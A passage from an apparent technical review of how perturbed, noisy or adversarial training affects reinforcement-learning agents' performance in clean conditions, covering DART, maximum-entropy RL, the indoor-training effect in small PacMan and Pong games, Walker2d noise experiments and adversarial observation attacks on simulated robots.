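When the transition function is also uncertain, the penalty gains a second term, γβ‖v‖‖π‖, where β limits the change in transition probabilities and v is the vector of state values. This term penalizes a policy more for concentrating on a few actions when the state values are large in magnitude. To guarantee that repeatedly applying their equation converges to a solution, Derman and colleagues require β to be less than about (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states,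 that limit is only about 0.001, so in long tasks the guarantee covers only very slight perturbations of the transition probabilities.

Their experiment compared computing time but not clean performance. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds by solving the worst-case problem directly. Whether the penalty improves clean performance should depend on the data, as it did for the straight line. A designer can shrink the uncertainty set as the estimates improve, but an adversary of fixed strength keeps the penalty at full size even when it is no longer useful.

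An experimenter can test whether regularisation caused a gain by removing the perturbation and applying the equivalent regulariser directly. For small sensor noise, this is a penalty on how sharply the policy's output changes with its input. For random jumps, it is a lower discount factor. If regularisation caused the gain, most of it should remain.

### Practice at recovering from mistakes

Perturbation also changes which states the agent learns about. This is clearest in imitation learning, because the learner doesn't choose its own training states. In behaviour cloning, a common form of imitation learning, a supervisor performs the task and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. A good supervisor rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct one. When the learner makes a small error, it enters a state it has not seen, where it is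 more likely to make another.

Suppose a learner errs on 1 per cent of steps while on the supervisor's path and on every step after leaving it. Over 100 steps, it makes 37 errors on average. A learner that could return to the path straight after each error would average one.

*DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the supervisor's commands during demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the supervisor steers it back. The recording pairs each state with the action the supervisor intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out, so the learner gets examples of corrections without learning to imitate the noise. The finished policy runs without added noise.

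The size of the noise matters because the aim is to visit the states that the learner's own errors will lead to. DART first trains a policy on some demonstrations and measures how far its actions differ from the supervisor's. It then uses noise that varies in the same pattern as those differences, scaled to match the error expected of the final policy. For example, if the learner tends to steer wrongly but brakes correctly, most of the noise goes into the steering.

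Laskey and colleagues support this with a bound. Suppose each step's error is between 0 and 1, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's runs differ from the noisy demonstrations. Over T steps, the learner's total error on its own runs differs from its total error on the demonstrations by at most T√(D/2). Gaussian noise keeps D finite. Without noise, D is infinite whenever the learner departs from a deterministic supervisor, because it then produces runs that the supervisor never would. The bound is weak because the total error cannot exceed T anyway, so it is informative only when D is below 2.

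The experiments are more persuasive. In the main one, four people taught a Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise at three times the measured variance, and noise at six times. Every policy therefore learned from 40 demonstrations. The researchers tested the policies from 20 starting arrangements, and the person who told the robot when to grasp did not know which policy was running. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those trained with noise at three times the variance and 72 per cent at six times.

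This is a direct case of perturbed training beating clean training in clean deployment, with equal numbers of demonstrations. With only four teachers, the difference between 79 and 72 is weak evidence about the best noise level, but the 30-point gain over ordinary demonstrations is large.

Laskey and colleagues also used four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained network as the supervisor. They measured the proposed mechanism directly by comparing the learner's error in states the supervisor visited with its error in states it reached on its own. The gap between the two errors closed in all four tasks with DART, and more slowly with ordinary cloning. DART also matched DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the supervisor labels the states the learner reaches. In the most complex task, a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward during demonstrations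 by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80 per cent less than the supervisor.

Untuned noise of equal size in every direction performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. In other tests, noise with a random pattern could do as well as DART if its overall size was right, but noise that was too weak or too strong could greatly increase the learner's errors. Laskey and colleagues add that noise brings no improvement if the learner can represent the supervisor's policy perfectly and has enough data. Such a learner never leaves the supervisor's path, so it doesn't need to learn how to recover.

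A reinforcement learner is less exposed to this problem because it practises in the states that its own mistakes lead to. It can still get too little practice in states that its current policy seldom reaches. This is one reason to measure how much two agents' exploration overlaps, as Bono and colleagues did in arcade games. To test whether coverage explains a gain, an experimenter can start some of the clean-trained agent's episodes in the unusual states that the perturbed-trained agent visited, without adding noise. If the clean-trained agent catches up, the perturbation helped by taking the other agent to those states.

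### Randomness in the policy itself

An agent can also perturb its own behaviour. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. It maximises the average of

Σ [r(s, a) + αH(π(· | s))],

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in state s. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and ln 2, or 0.69, when it tosses a fair coin between two. The coefficient α sets how much variety is worth compared with reward.

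Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this objective protects against certain changes in the reward. One of their examples is a single choice between two actions that pay 2 and 1. Let an adversary replace the rewards r(a) with any r̃(a) that satisfy

ln Σ exp[r(a) − r̃(a)] ≤ ε.

The adversary may cut one reward substantially, but not both. The lowest average reward it can impose on a policy equals the policy's original average reward plus the policy's entropy, minus ε. Since ε is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy (with α = 1) also has the highest worst-case average reward.

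That policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. If ε is ln 2, its worst case is 1.62, compared with 1.31 for always taking the better action. With the original rewards, however, it earns an average of 1.73 instead of 2, a loss of 0.27, at least if the agent keeps choosing at random in deployment.

For changes in the transition function, Eysenbach and Levine prove less. They show only that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the agent must train on a different reward from the one it is meant to earn. If episodes last T steps and r is always positive, the training reward is

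(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a).

The logarithm makes the agent averse to very low rewards. The entropy of the next state makes it prefer situations where the outcome is already random, because an adversary has less to exploit there. Computing that entropy requires knowing the transition function, unless the randomness is the same in every state.

The adversary can concentrate its budget of changes in a few states or spread it over many. The theorem covers a budget at least as large as the total entropy of the policy's choices over the episode, so a policy with more varied choices has a guarantee against a larger set of changes. The theorem doesn't guarantee robustness for the reward the agent trains on. Eysenbach and Levine also leave open whether the guarantee extends to the uncertainty sets that are standard in robust control, and Derman and colleagues call the connection to uncertain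 transitions weak. The theorem also doesn't limit how much the agent loses in the clean environment.

The theory also doesn't provide an easier way to get robust policies in general. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of possible rewards, maximum-entropy training on some reward yields an optimal robust policy. But the proof constructs that reward from the robust policy, so a designer would have to find that policy first.

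Eysenbach and Levine's experiments suggest how varied choices can help in practice. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal. An agent trained without the entropy term always used the same route and nearly always hit an obstacle that the experimenters added after training. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the agent had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.

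These comparisons used two different learning algorithms, so something other than entropy might explain the results. Another test avoids this problem by changing only the entropy coefficient. The experimenters moved the puck mid-episode, and only the agent with the largest coefficient withstood the larger disturbances. All the agents did well when nobody moved the puck. In this task, varied behaviour therefore did little visible harm to performance in clean deployment, but it did not clearly improve it either.

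Adding random noise to a finished policy does not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine added noise to the actions of an agent trained without this reward. The agent could then get past a new obstacle, but it also strayed into areas with heavy penalties. The maximum-entropy agent kept its actions precise near those areas and varied them elsewhere.

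### How perturbation makes learning harder

Noise can also prevent a learner from finding a policy that it would easily have found without noise, partly because returns become more variable. In the clean cliff task, the agent can learn from one walk that the short route returns 6. With a slip probability of 0.05, the route returns 6 on most walks and between −21 and −24 on the rest, for an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 11. The safe route returns 2. The agent needs about 300 walks along the short route before the difference between the two averages is twice its standard error. With fewer walks, it may well choose the wrong route for the noise it trained in. The indoor-training effect requires this kind of failure.

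Noise on a network's inputs has a similar drawback. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, note that averaging out the noise takes many more presentations of the examples. An agent trained under perturbation may therefore need more training to benefit from regularisation.

Perturbation can also weaken the learning signal by making success rare. Suppose the only reward comes after 50 correct steps, and an exploring agent finds it in 1 per cent of clean episodes, or about ten times in 1,000. If noise ends the episode with a probability of 0.05 at each step, the agent would complete only 8 per cent of those successful runs, so it can expect fewer than one success in 1,000 episodes. Random jumps weaken the signal even when they don't end the episode. With ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the weight of a reward 50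 steps away falls from 0.61 to 0.003.

In the extreme case, perturbation removes what the agent needed to learn. Suppose a light shows whether the reward is on the left or the right, and the training noise reverses the light half the time. Following the light then earns no more than ignoring it, so the agent has no reason to learn what it means. In deployment, where the light is always correct, the agent can only guess. More training won't help with this, although it would help with the variable returns beside the cliff.

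### Telling the mechanisms apart

A gain in clean performance is not enough to identify its cause, but the possible explanations lead to different predictions. If the perturbation helps by regularising, its benefit should shrink as the agent gathers more data, and noise of a fixed strength should eventually do harm. Regularisation is therefore a better explanation for gains in agents that learn from a small fixed data set than in agents that can generate millions of fresh episodes in a simulator. It may still matter in a simulator if all the episodes use the same few levels or maps.

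Perturbation may help by reducing overfitting or by giving the learner practice at recovery. Varying the kind of data added distinguishes these explanations better than varying the amount alone, because with enough data a learner that can copy its supervisor perfectly stops benefiting from either. More clean demonstrations along the same path should reduce overfitting but do little for a learner that cannot get back to the path. Examples from off the path should help that learner much more.

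Varied behaviour should matter most where a task has several workable routes and one may become blocked. An experimenter can test whether an agent's advantage depends on varying its actions during deployment by making the trained agent always take its most probable action. If the advantage disappears, it depended on that variation. If it remains, the randomness helped during training, for instance by leading the agent to better states.

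If perturbation hurts an agent by making returns more variable, the loss should shrink with more training, but a loss due to missing information should persist. The benefit of regularisation also shrinks with more data, so an agent trained under perturbation may be ahead early in training and behind later, or the reverse. A comparison at a single training budget could find either result, so it needs to cover several.

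## Experiments with random noise in games and simulated control

Bono and colleagues named the indoor-training effect after a tennis player who masters the strokes in a calm hall before playing in the wind. In their main experiments, they often found it among agents that had each practised for 1,000 games. Nearly all of their large study concerns clean training for noisy deployment. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller comparison on a simulated walking robot, in which they also tested noise-trained agents in clean conditions (*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

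### Sixty small games

Bono and colleagues wrote versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout on small grids because their method requires a complete list of the game's states. In PacMan, the agent moves one square at a time through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. It gains 20 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 200 if a ghost catches it. The agent's moves always succeed, so only the ghosts are unpredictable in the clean game. In Pong, the agent plays against a computer-controlled paddle, and in Breakout, it knocks out bricks with a ball.

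Bono and colleagues made 60 game variants. Of these, 54 combine three PacMan mazes, two Pong courts and three Breakout layouts with three noise levels (none, low and high) and, in PacMan and Pong, three ways for the opponent to move. The other six are PacMan variants with a ghost that can teleport. By this count, 36 of the 54 contain injected noise, and 18 are the clean games they are based on. Bono and colleagues report that clean-trained agents won in several variants but don't say how many of the 60.

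Most of the agents learned with tables. For each state s and action a, such an agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from taking that action there. In Q-learning, it corrects the entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new outcome moves the estimate. SARSA, the study's other table-based algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next.

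Bono and colleagues combined both algorithms with two ways of exploring. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. A Boltzmann agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so it seldom picks an action whose Q is well below the highest, and lowering the temperature τ makes such picks rarer.

They averaged their results over 500 agents, testing each one in ten games after every ten games of training. In the hardest PacMan maze, the clean-trained agents performed better with both algorithms, both ways of exploring and both noise levels, and they stayed ahead until the learning curves flattened. These agents also did better in other PacMan mazes, in Pong and in Breakout. *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article with a long supplement, adds an experiment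 with DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. It reports the same pattern for 50 DQN agents, each trained on PacMan for 10,000 games.

The differences were significant at p < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with 500 agents in each group, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that level, so the tests do not show that the effect is large.

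### What the injected noise does

Before each game, Bono and colleagues draw a random number δ for every entry in the transition table. It comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. If p(s′) is the clean probability that an action leads to state s′, the noisy probability is

[|S|p(s′) + δ(s′)] / [|S| + Σδ],

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all possible next states.

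Taken literally, this formula produces negative probabilities. A transition that is impossible in the clean game has p = 0, so its numerator is δ, which is negative half the time. Bono and colleagues do not explain how their program handles these entries. Bono's master's thesis on the same method, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does not explain it either, and describes no step between adding the noise and rescaling.

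The simplest remedy would be to set negative entries to zero. The average of δ would then be σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Over all the next states the noise would add up to about 0.4σ|S|, and the clean probabilities to |S|. The share of steps that follow the noise instead of the rules would be

0.4σ / (1 + 0.4σ),

which is about 4 per cent at low noise and 17 per cent at high noise. The game would jump to an arbitrary arrangement of the agent and the ghosts about once in 26 steps at low noise and once in six at high noise. If the program took absolute values instead, the shares would be about 7 and 29 per cent.

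The factor |S| keeps this share from depending on the number of states. Bono points out in the thesis that without it, legal moves would become very rare in large games. In a game with 1,000 states, they would make up only about 2 per cent of steps even at low noise. She also reports that in preliminary tests, people coped with the noisy game worse than the trained agents did.

Rathnam and colleagues proved that, in one case, noise changes the best policy in the same way as lowering the discount factor. Random jumps are close to that case. The theorem does not strictly cover them, but drawing new noise before every game averages out the differences between table entries. Bono and colleagues' supplement gives the discount factor as 0.9, so with negative entries set to zero, the equivalent discount factors would be roughly 0.87 and 0.75.

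An agent with a discount of 0.9 looks about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps ahead. With the lower discounts, it would look about seven and four steps ahead. In a small maze, where the next pellet is usually close, looking seven steps ahead will often lead to the same move as looking ten. The low noise may therefore barely change the best policy but still make it much harder to learn.

### How the noise could spoil learning

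Bono and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.05, so each new outcome moves the agent's estimate of an action's value 5 per cent of the way towards that outcome. Suppose the agent rates an action at about zero, takes it, and then lands on a ghost because of a random jump. The loss of 200 points lowers the estimate by 10, half the value of a pellet, even though the jump caused the loss. The agent then has to try the action about 14 more times to halve the error. In the supplement, the penalty is 500 and a pellet is worth 10, which would make the error larger.

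A Boltzmann agent may never make those tries. At Bono and colleagues' temperature of 1.5, an agent that underrates one of two equally good actions by 10 points picks it about 800 times less often than the other.

An ε-greedy agent keeps trying every action in the states it visits, so it should recover sooner. But the ε-greedy agents also did worse after noisy training, so this trap cannot be the whole explanation. A constant learning rate may also contribute. With a constant rate, each estimate depends mainly on the last few dozen outcomes and keeps fluctuating however long training lasts. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the learning rate shrinks over time and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

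Bono and colleagues say their agents had converged by 1,000 episodes, but with a constant learning rate, a learning curve can flatten while the policy is still well short of the best one. They took their settings from earlier work and list the same values for training with and without noise. A smaller or decaying learning rate might suit the noise-trained agents better, and their results don't show how much of the gap would remain after that change.

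### How far the agents' exploration overlapped

Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in where the agents had been. They listed every combination of state and action that either agent tried, and measured the percentage that only one of them tried:

D = P_L + P_G.

P_L is the percentage of combinations that only the noise-trained agent tried, and P_G is the percentage that only the clean-trained agent tried. If both agents tried 80 per cent of the combinations, only the noise-trained agent tried another 15 per cent, and only the clean-trained agent tried the last 5 per cent, then D is 20.

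In one PacMan maze where the clean-trained agent won, D was close to zero. In another, where it lost, a large share of the combinations belonged to only one agent. On average, D was higher in the games that the noise-trained agent won, both in PacMan and in Pong. According to MIT News, the researchers think the clean-trained agent has an advantage when both agents explore the same combinations, because it learns the rules without interference. When the combinations differ, they think the noise-trained agent may have learned something that the clean game never required, as when a tennis player who has practised only the forehand needs a backhand outdoors.

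This is plausible for tabular agents, which learn nothing about a state until they visit it. Random jumps take the agent to states it would otherwise miss. If the clean game is small enough for the agent to visit nearly every state anyway, noisy training adds little useful practice, and the interference remains.

The published article probably has the definition of the reward gap backwards. In it, Bono and colleagues define the gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's, and report that it correlates with D at 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong. This would mean that clean-trained agents did better relative to noise-trained agents the more the exploration differed, which seems to contradict their explanation. In the earlier version, they give the same two coefficients but subtract the other way round, which fits both their explanation and the averages.

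Even with the sign corrected, the correlations are modest. Squaring them suggests that D accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the ranking of the PacMan games and 7 per cent in Pong. D also rises in the same way whether the noise-trained agent explored more or less than its rival. In the earlier version, the researchers claimed that noise-trained agents won only when they had explored a large set of combinations that the other agent had missed. In the published article, they claim only that the two agents' exploration differed. The maze and the ghost's behaviour could also affect exploration and reward separately, so the correlation does not establish that exploration caused the gap.

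### Other ghosts and other paddles

Characters do not leap across the board in ordinary PacMan, so Bono and colleagues also tested more natural changes to the games. According to MIT News, in one variation the ghosts moved normally but were more likely to go up or down than left or right, and agents trained without noise still did better.

The article's main PacMan result of this kind, however, involves a ghost that can still teleport. With probability p, the ghost picks one of the four directions at random, and if a wall blocks that direction, it teleports to a random place. In a corridor where walls block two directions, it teleports on 10 per cent of steps at p = 0.2 and on 25 per cent at p = 0.5. Agents trained with an ordinary random ghost beat agents trained with the teleporting ghost when both faced the teleporting ghost. Because the teleporting ghost behaves much as it would under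 injected noise, the result adds little independent evidence.

Pong provides a more independent test. Bono and colleagues compared a paddle that moves towards the ball with probability p, and at random otherwise, with one that always moves at random. But their text and figure captions are inconsistent about the direction of transfer. In the text, the agents that won had trained against the random paddle and faced the one that follows the ball, while the captions have the two paddles the other way round.

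A following paddle is more predictable than a random one, so it matters which one the agents trained against. If the text is right, agents trained against the random paddle did better against the following one, which would be the study's only sign that noisier training can help in calmer conditions. If the captions are right, this is another case of calmer training helping in noisier conditions. The margin was small either way, and a following paddle is also a stronger opponent, so the two games differ in more than their randomness.

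### The missing clean test

In the supplement, Bono and colleagues test clean-trained PacMan agents without noise and with noise of standard deviation 1. At that noise level, about 29 per cent of steps would be random jumps if negative entries were set to zero. For agents trained in injected noise, the paper reports performance only in the noise used for training, not in the clean game.

The clean-trained agents would probably do better in the missing test on the clean game, since they trained on that game and were ahead even in the conditions the other agents trained in. This is still a guess, because after 1,000 games they may well have fallen short of the best clean policy. A noise-trained agent that had seen more of the maze could then outscore them.

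Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only these games, and they leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses a neural network. Their DQN experiment addresses that question, but only in PacMan. They also suggest that robots could learn essential skills in simplified settings before they face noise, though a robot's task is very different from learning a table of moves in a small maze.

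### A walking robot with and without noise

Zhao and colleagues ran the clean test for agents with neural networks. Their most detailed comparison uses Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for walking forward. They trained it with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, so the budgets were equal in the unit that Patterson and colleagues recommend. They trained 12 policies per condition and tested each in 20 episodes.

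The experiments added four kinds of variation, one at a time: sensor noise, action noise, environment noise and domain randomisation. Environment noise redraws physical properties such as wind and friction at every step, and domain randomisation varies the same properties. The perturbed agents were trained at a strength of 0.2 and tested at 0 (the clean environment), 0.2 and 0.4. The average returns were as follows.

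| Kind of variation | Training | Tested clean | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Clean | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Sensor noise | Perturbed | 3,683 | 3,036 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | Clean | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| Action noise | Perturbed | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |
| Environment noise | Clean | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Environment noise | Perturbed | 3,762 | 3,225 | 2,660 |
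| Domain randomisation | Clean | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |
| Domain randomisation | Perturbed | 3,418 | 2,985 | 2,468 |

In the clean column, training with sensor noise lowered the score by 41 points (about 1 per cent) and training with action noise lowered it by 82 (about 2 per cent), while training with environment noise raised it by 6. These differences are too small to interpret, because the four clean-trained scores in that column measure the same thing and still range from 3,679 to 3,756. Domain randomisation lowered the score by 307 points, or 8 per cent, although its distribution centres on the standard robot and so includes conditions very close to the clean ones.

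If the spreads that Zhao and colleagues report are standard deviations across the 12 policies, none of the four differences is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the small differences for sensor and action noise could still reflect a real loss of up to about a tenth of the score. The walking robot results therefore give no evidence that perturbed training improves clean performance, and weak evidence that training with sensor or action noise of this strength does little harm to clean performance.

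When tested under sensor or action noise, agents trained with the same type of noise scored higher than agents trained without it. They scored 514 points more under sensor noise of 0.2 and 948 more under action noise of 0.2, and they were still ahead at 0.4, a level not used in training. Taking the averages at face value, training with action noise is worthwhile if more than about 8 per cent of the deployment has action noise of 0.2, since the training loses 82 points in clean conditions and 82/(82 + 948) = 0.08. The figure for sensor noise is about 7 per cent.

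Matched training gave no clear benefit against environment noise. Agents trained with domain randomisation scored 243 points lower than clean-trained agents, even when the test physics came from the randomised training distribution. The difference is in the same direction as the indoor-training effect, but with 12 policies in each group it could easily be due to chance.

During training, the agents with sensor noise averaged 1,424, less than half the clean-trained agents' 3,129, but in the clean test they were only 41 points behind. Sensor noise makes the task harder, so a low score during noisy training does not mean that the agent has learned a poor policy for clean conditions.

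### When sensor noise prevents learning

The walking robot is a favourable case for sensor noise. Zhao and colleagues also compared training methods on four other simulated tasks: a hopping robot, HalfCheetah, a pendulum that the agent balances on a cart, and a double pendulum. For each method, they added up the test returns across a range of perturbation strengths, weighting each return by the interval between strengths. These scores combine mild and strong tests, so they do not isolate how much training under perturbation lowers returns in clean conditions.

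One set of tests comes close to clean deployment for agents trained with sensor noise of 0.2, because the sensors are clean and only the physics varies from episode to episode. The table compares these agents with agents trained on varied physics and with clean-trained agents that have a smaller neural network (16 units per layer instead of 64).

| Task | Clean training | Training on varied physics | Training with sensor noise | Clean training, smaller network |
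|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,314 | 2,316 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,168 | 1,970 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,589 | 3,035 |
| Pendulum | 942 | 999 | 775 | 999 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 8,174 | 1,179 | 8,032 |

Sensor noise nearly doubled HalfCheetah's score and cut the double pendulum's by 83 per cent. The other three differences are within the range of chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute such losses to a greater risk that learning fails altogether. The agent has to react to small changes in angle to balance two linked poles, and noise of this size may hide those changes. Removing the noise afterwards does not help an agent that never learned to balance. The same noise strength lowered Walker2d's score in the clean test by about 1 per cent, so a developer cannot assume that a noise level that is safe for one task is safe for another.

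Training on varied physics was more dependable, with the higher average score in all five tasks. The gains for HalfCheetah and the double pendulum were large compared with the variation between training runs. However, these tests measure performance under the same conditions the agents trained on, and Walker2d had a better total but a lower score in the clean test.

The smaller network achieved much of the same improvement without any perturbation. On the double pendulum, it scored 1,018 points more than the standard network, while varied physics added 1,160. On HalfCheetah, the gains were 1,164 and 1,877. This fits the idea that perturbation partly acts as regularisation. On Walker2d, clean training with an entropy reward scored 3,272, higher than every other method in the table. A developer who compares perturbed training only with a standard clean-trained agent can therefore credit the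 perturbation with gains that a simpler change to clean training would also bring.

### Why matched training helped the robot and not the PacMan agents

The two studies disagree about whether an agent should train in the noise it will face, which may be because they used different kinds of noise. A walking robot can compensate for unreliable motors, for example by choosing a gait that leaves more room for error, and training with the noise can teach it to do so. A PacMan agent cannot make random jumps rarer or choose where they lead. It can learn what to do after a jump, but otherwise the jumps mostly add variance to its estimates. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear benefit from matched training when wind and friction changed at every step, which the robot could not prevent either.

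Training length may be another reason. Zhao and colleagues tracked a Walker2d agent during clean training and found that its performance across noisy tests rose at first, then fell while its training score kept improving. A clean-trained agent may thus be most robust partway through training, when a noise-trained agent still has much to learn.

Bono and colleagues trained their DQN agents for 10,000 games, which counts against this explanation, although DQN agents learn more slowly per game than table-based ones, as Bono notes in her thesis. A direct test would train the table-based agents for 10 and 100 times as many games, with a decreasing learning rate, and have both groups play both the clean and noisy games at each stage.

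## Experiments with adversarial training in games and simulated control

An adversary can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) changed each sensor reading of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by up to 0.15 standard deviations. Random changes within that limit lowered the average return of an agent trained without perturbations from 5,917 to 5,674. The most damaging changes they found lowered it to −128.

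Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks during training. In simulation, it has reduced the agent's return in clean conditions by anywhere from nothing to nearly half, depending on the task, the learning algorithm and the strength of the attacks. In a few cases, the adversarially trained agent did better in clean conditions than the agent trained without attacks.

### The training loop

The adversary is usually a second neural network. At each step, it receives the true state and chooses a change within its limit. An adversary that attacks observations replaces the state s with a nearby state s̃. The agent chooses its action based on s̃, but the environment's next state still depends on s. Other adversaries alter the agent's command on its way to the motors, or apply forces to the robot's body. The agent then receives reward r and the adversary receives −r.

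The two take turns learning. The trainer first freezes the agent and trains the adversary to lower its return, then freezes the adversary and trains the agent on the attacked episodes. This repeats many times, because each improvement in the agent removes some weaknesses and may create others. For attacks on observations, the objective is

max over policies π of [min over adversaries ν in B(ε) of J(ν, π)],

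where J(ν, π) is the agent's average discounted return under attack and B(ε) is the set of adversaries that keep every reading within ε of its true value. It resembles the objective of a robust Markov decision process, except that the worst case is over what the agent sees and not over how the world responds.

Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own policy. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that training often doesn't reach it, because doing so requires carefully balancing how fast the two sides learn. The adversary also needs its own practice in the environment, which roughly doubles the number of interaction steps.

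### From forces to observations

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017, in which an adversary applies disturbing forces during training. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, the resulting policies were robust in experiments but had no theoretical guarantee. Schott and colleagues point out that such an adversary can choose the worst disturbance separately at every step. This makes it equivalent to the rectangular uncertainty sets of robust planning, and it carries the same risk of making policies too cautious.

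Zhang and colleagues turned to observations in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the adversary changes only what the agent sees. They proved that an attack can do little damage if the policy reacts little to small changes in its input. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, give the bound as

max over s of [V(s) − V_attacked(s)] ≤ c × max over s and s̃ of D[π(· | s), π(· | s̃)].

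V(s) is the agent's value in state s without attacks, V_attacked(s) is its value under the worst attack, and c does not depend on the policy. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the policy gives to any one set of actions when it sees s̃ instead of s.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual training objective. For each state the agent visits, the program searches for the permitted s̃ that changes the agent's behaviour most. If the agent's command follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for that state is proportional to

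½[μ(s̃) − μ(s)]²/σ².

With σ at 0.5, an attack that shifts the average command by 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.08, and a shift of 0.4 gives 0.32. Bishop derived a similar penalty for random noise, but his penalty averages over random changes in the input, while this one uses the worst permitted change.

The agent in this method still trains in clean episodes, and the adversary appears only in the penalty. The method is therefore a milder form of perturbed training than the alternating loop.

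A smooth policy may still be fragile, because the smoothness penalty doesn't account for later consequences. Nakanishi and colleagues use an example much like the cliff walk to point out that the penalty doesn't teach an agent with unreliable sensors to take the longer, safer route. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning in the alternating loop so that training would take later consequences into account.

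Learning an attack is harder in video games, where the input is an image and the adversary has to set thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues simplified the task in 2022 by having the adversary choose only a harmful action for the agent to take. A separate calculation then finds a small change to the image that makes the agent take that action.

### Clean and attacked returns

Nakanishi and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the hopping robot, the two-legged walker and the four-legged Ant. They trained policies with PPO, which Zhao and colleagues had used in their noise experiments, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience.

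For SAC, they developed a way to attack the agent without training an adversary in the environment. Because the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, the agent's own value estimates also indicate which false readings would do most damage. Their adversary chooses a reading s̃ with a probability proportional to

exp[−V(s, s̃)/T],

where V(s, s̃) is the estimated value of being in state s and acting as if it were s̃. T is a temperature that controls how strongly the adversary favours damaging readings. At T = 4, a reading that costs the agent 8 points of return is 7.4 times as likely as one that costs nothing.

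The table compares clean-trained agents with three kinds of adversarially trained agent. "Penalty" is Zhang and colleagues' method from 2020, "learned adversary" is the alternating loop from 2021, and "value-based adversary" is the new method for SAC. Each pair of scores lists the clean-trained agent first. The attacked score is the lowest across eight kinds of attack. A change in clean return counts as a rise or a fall only if it is more than 5 per cent.

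| Task | Training method | Clean return | Change in clean return | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO, penalty | 5,917 ± 136 → 5,613 ± 146 | Falls (5%) | −128 ± 31 → 2,839 ± 1,492 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO, learned adversary | 5,917 ± 136 → 5,082 ± 106 | Falls (14%) | −128 ± 31 → 3,504 ± 720 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC, value-based adversary | 10,985 ± 117 → 5,881 ± 45 | Falls (46%) | −51 ± 267 → 3,584 ± 61 |
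| Hopper | PPO, penalty | 3,018 ± 879 → 3,617 ± 71 | Rises (20%) | 871 ± 146 → 1,528 ± 353 |
| Hopper | PPO, learned adversary | 3,018 ± 879 → 3,484 ± 333 | Rises (15%) | 871 ± 146 → 1,806 ± 665 |
| Hopper | SAC, value-based adversary | 3,199 ± 1 → 3,228 ± 2 | Holds | 2,979 ± 1 → 2,986 ± 3 |
| Walker2d | PPO, penalty | 3,895 ± 802 → 4,323 ± 6 | Rises (11%) | 540 ± 1,203 → 281 ± 898 |
| Walker2d | PPO, learned adversary | 3,895 ± 802 → 3,948 ± 84 | Holds | 540 ± 1,203 → 2,359 ± 1,721 |
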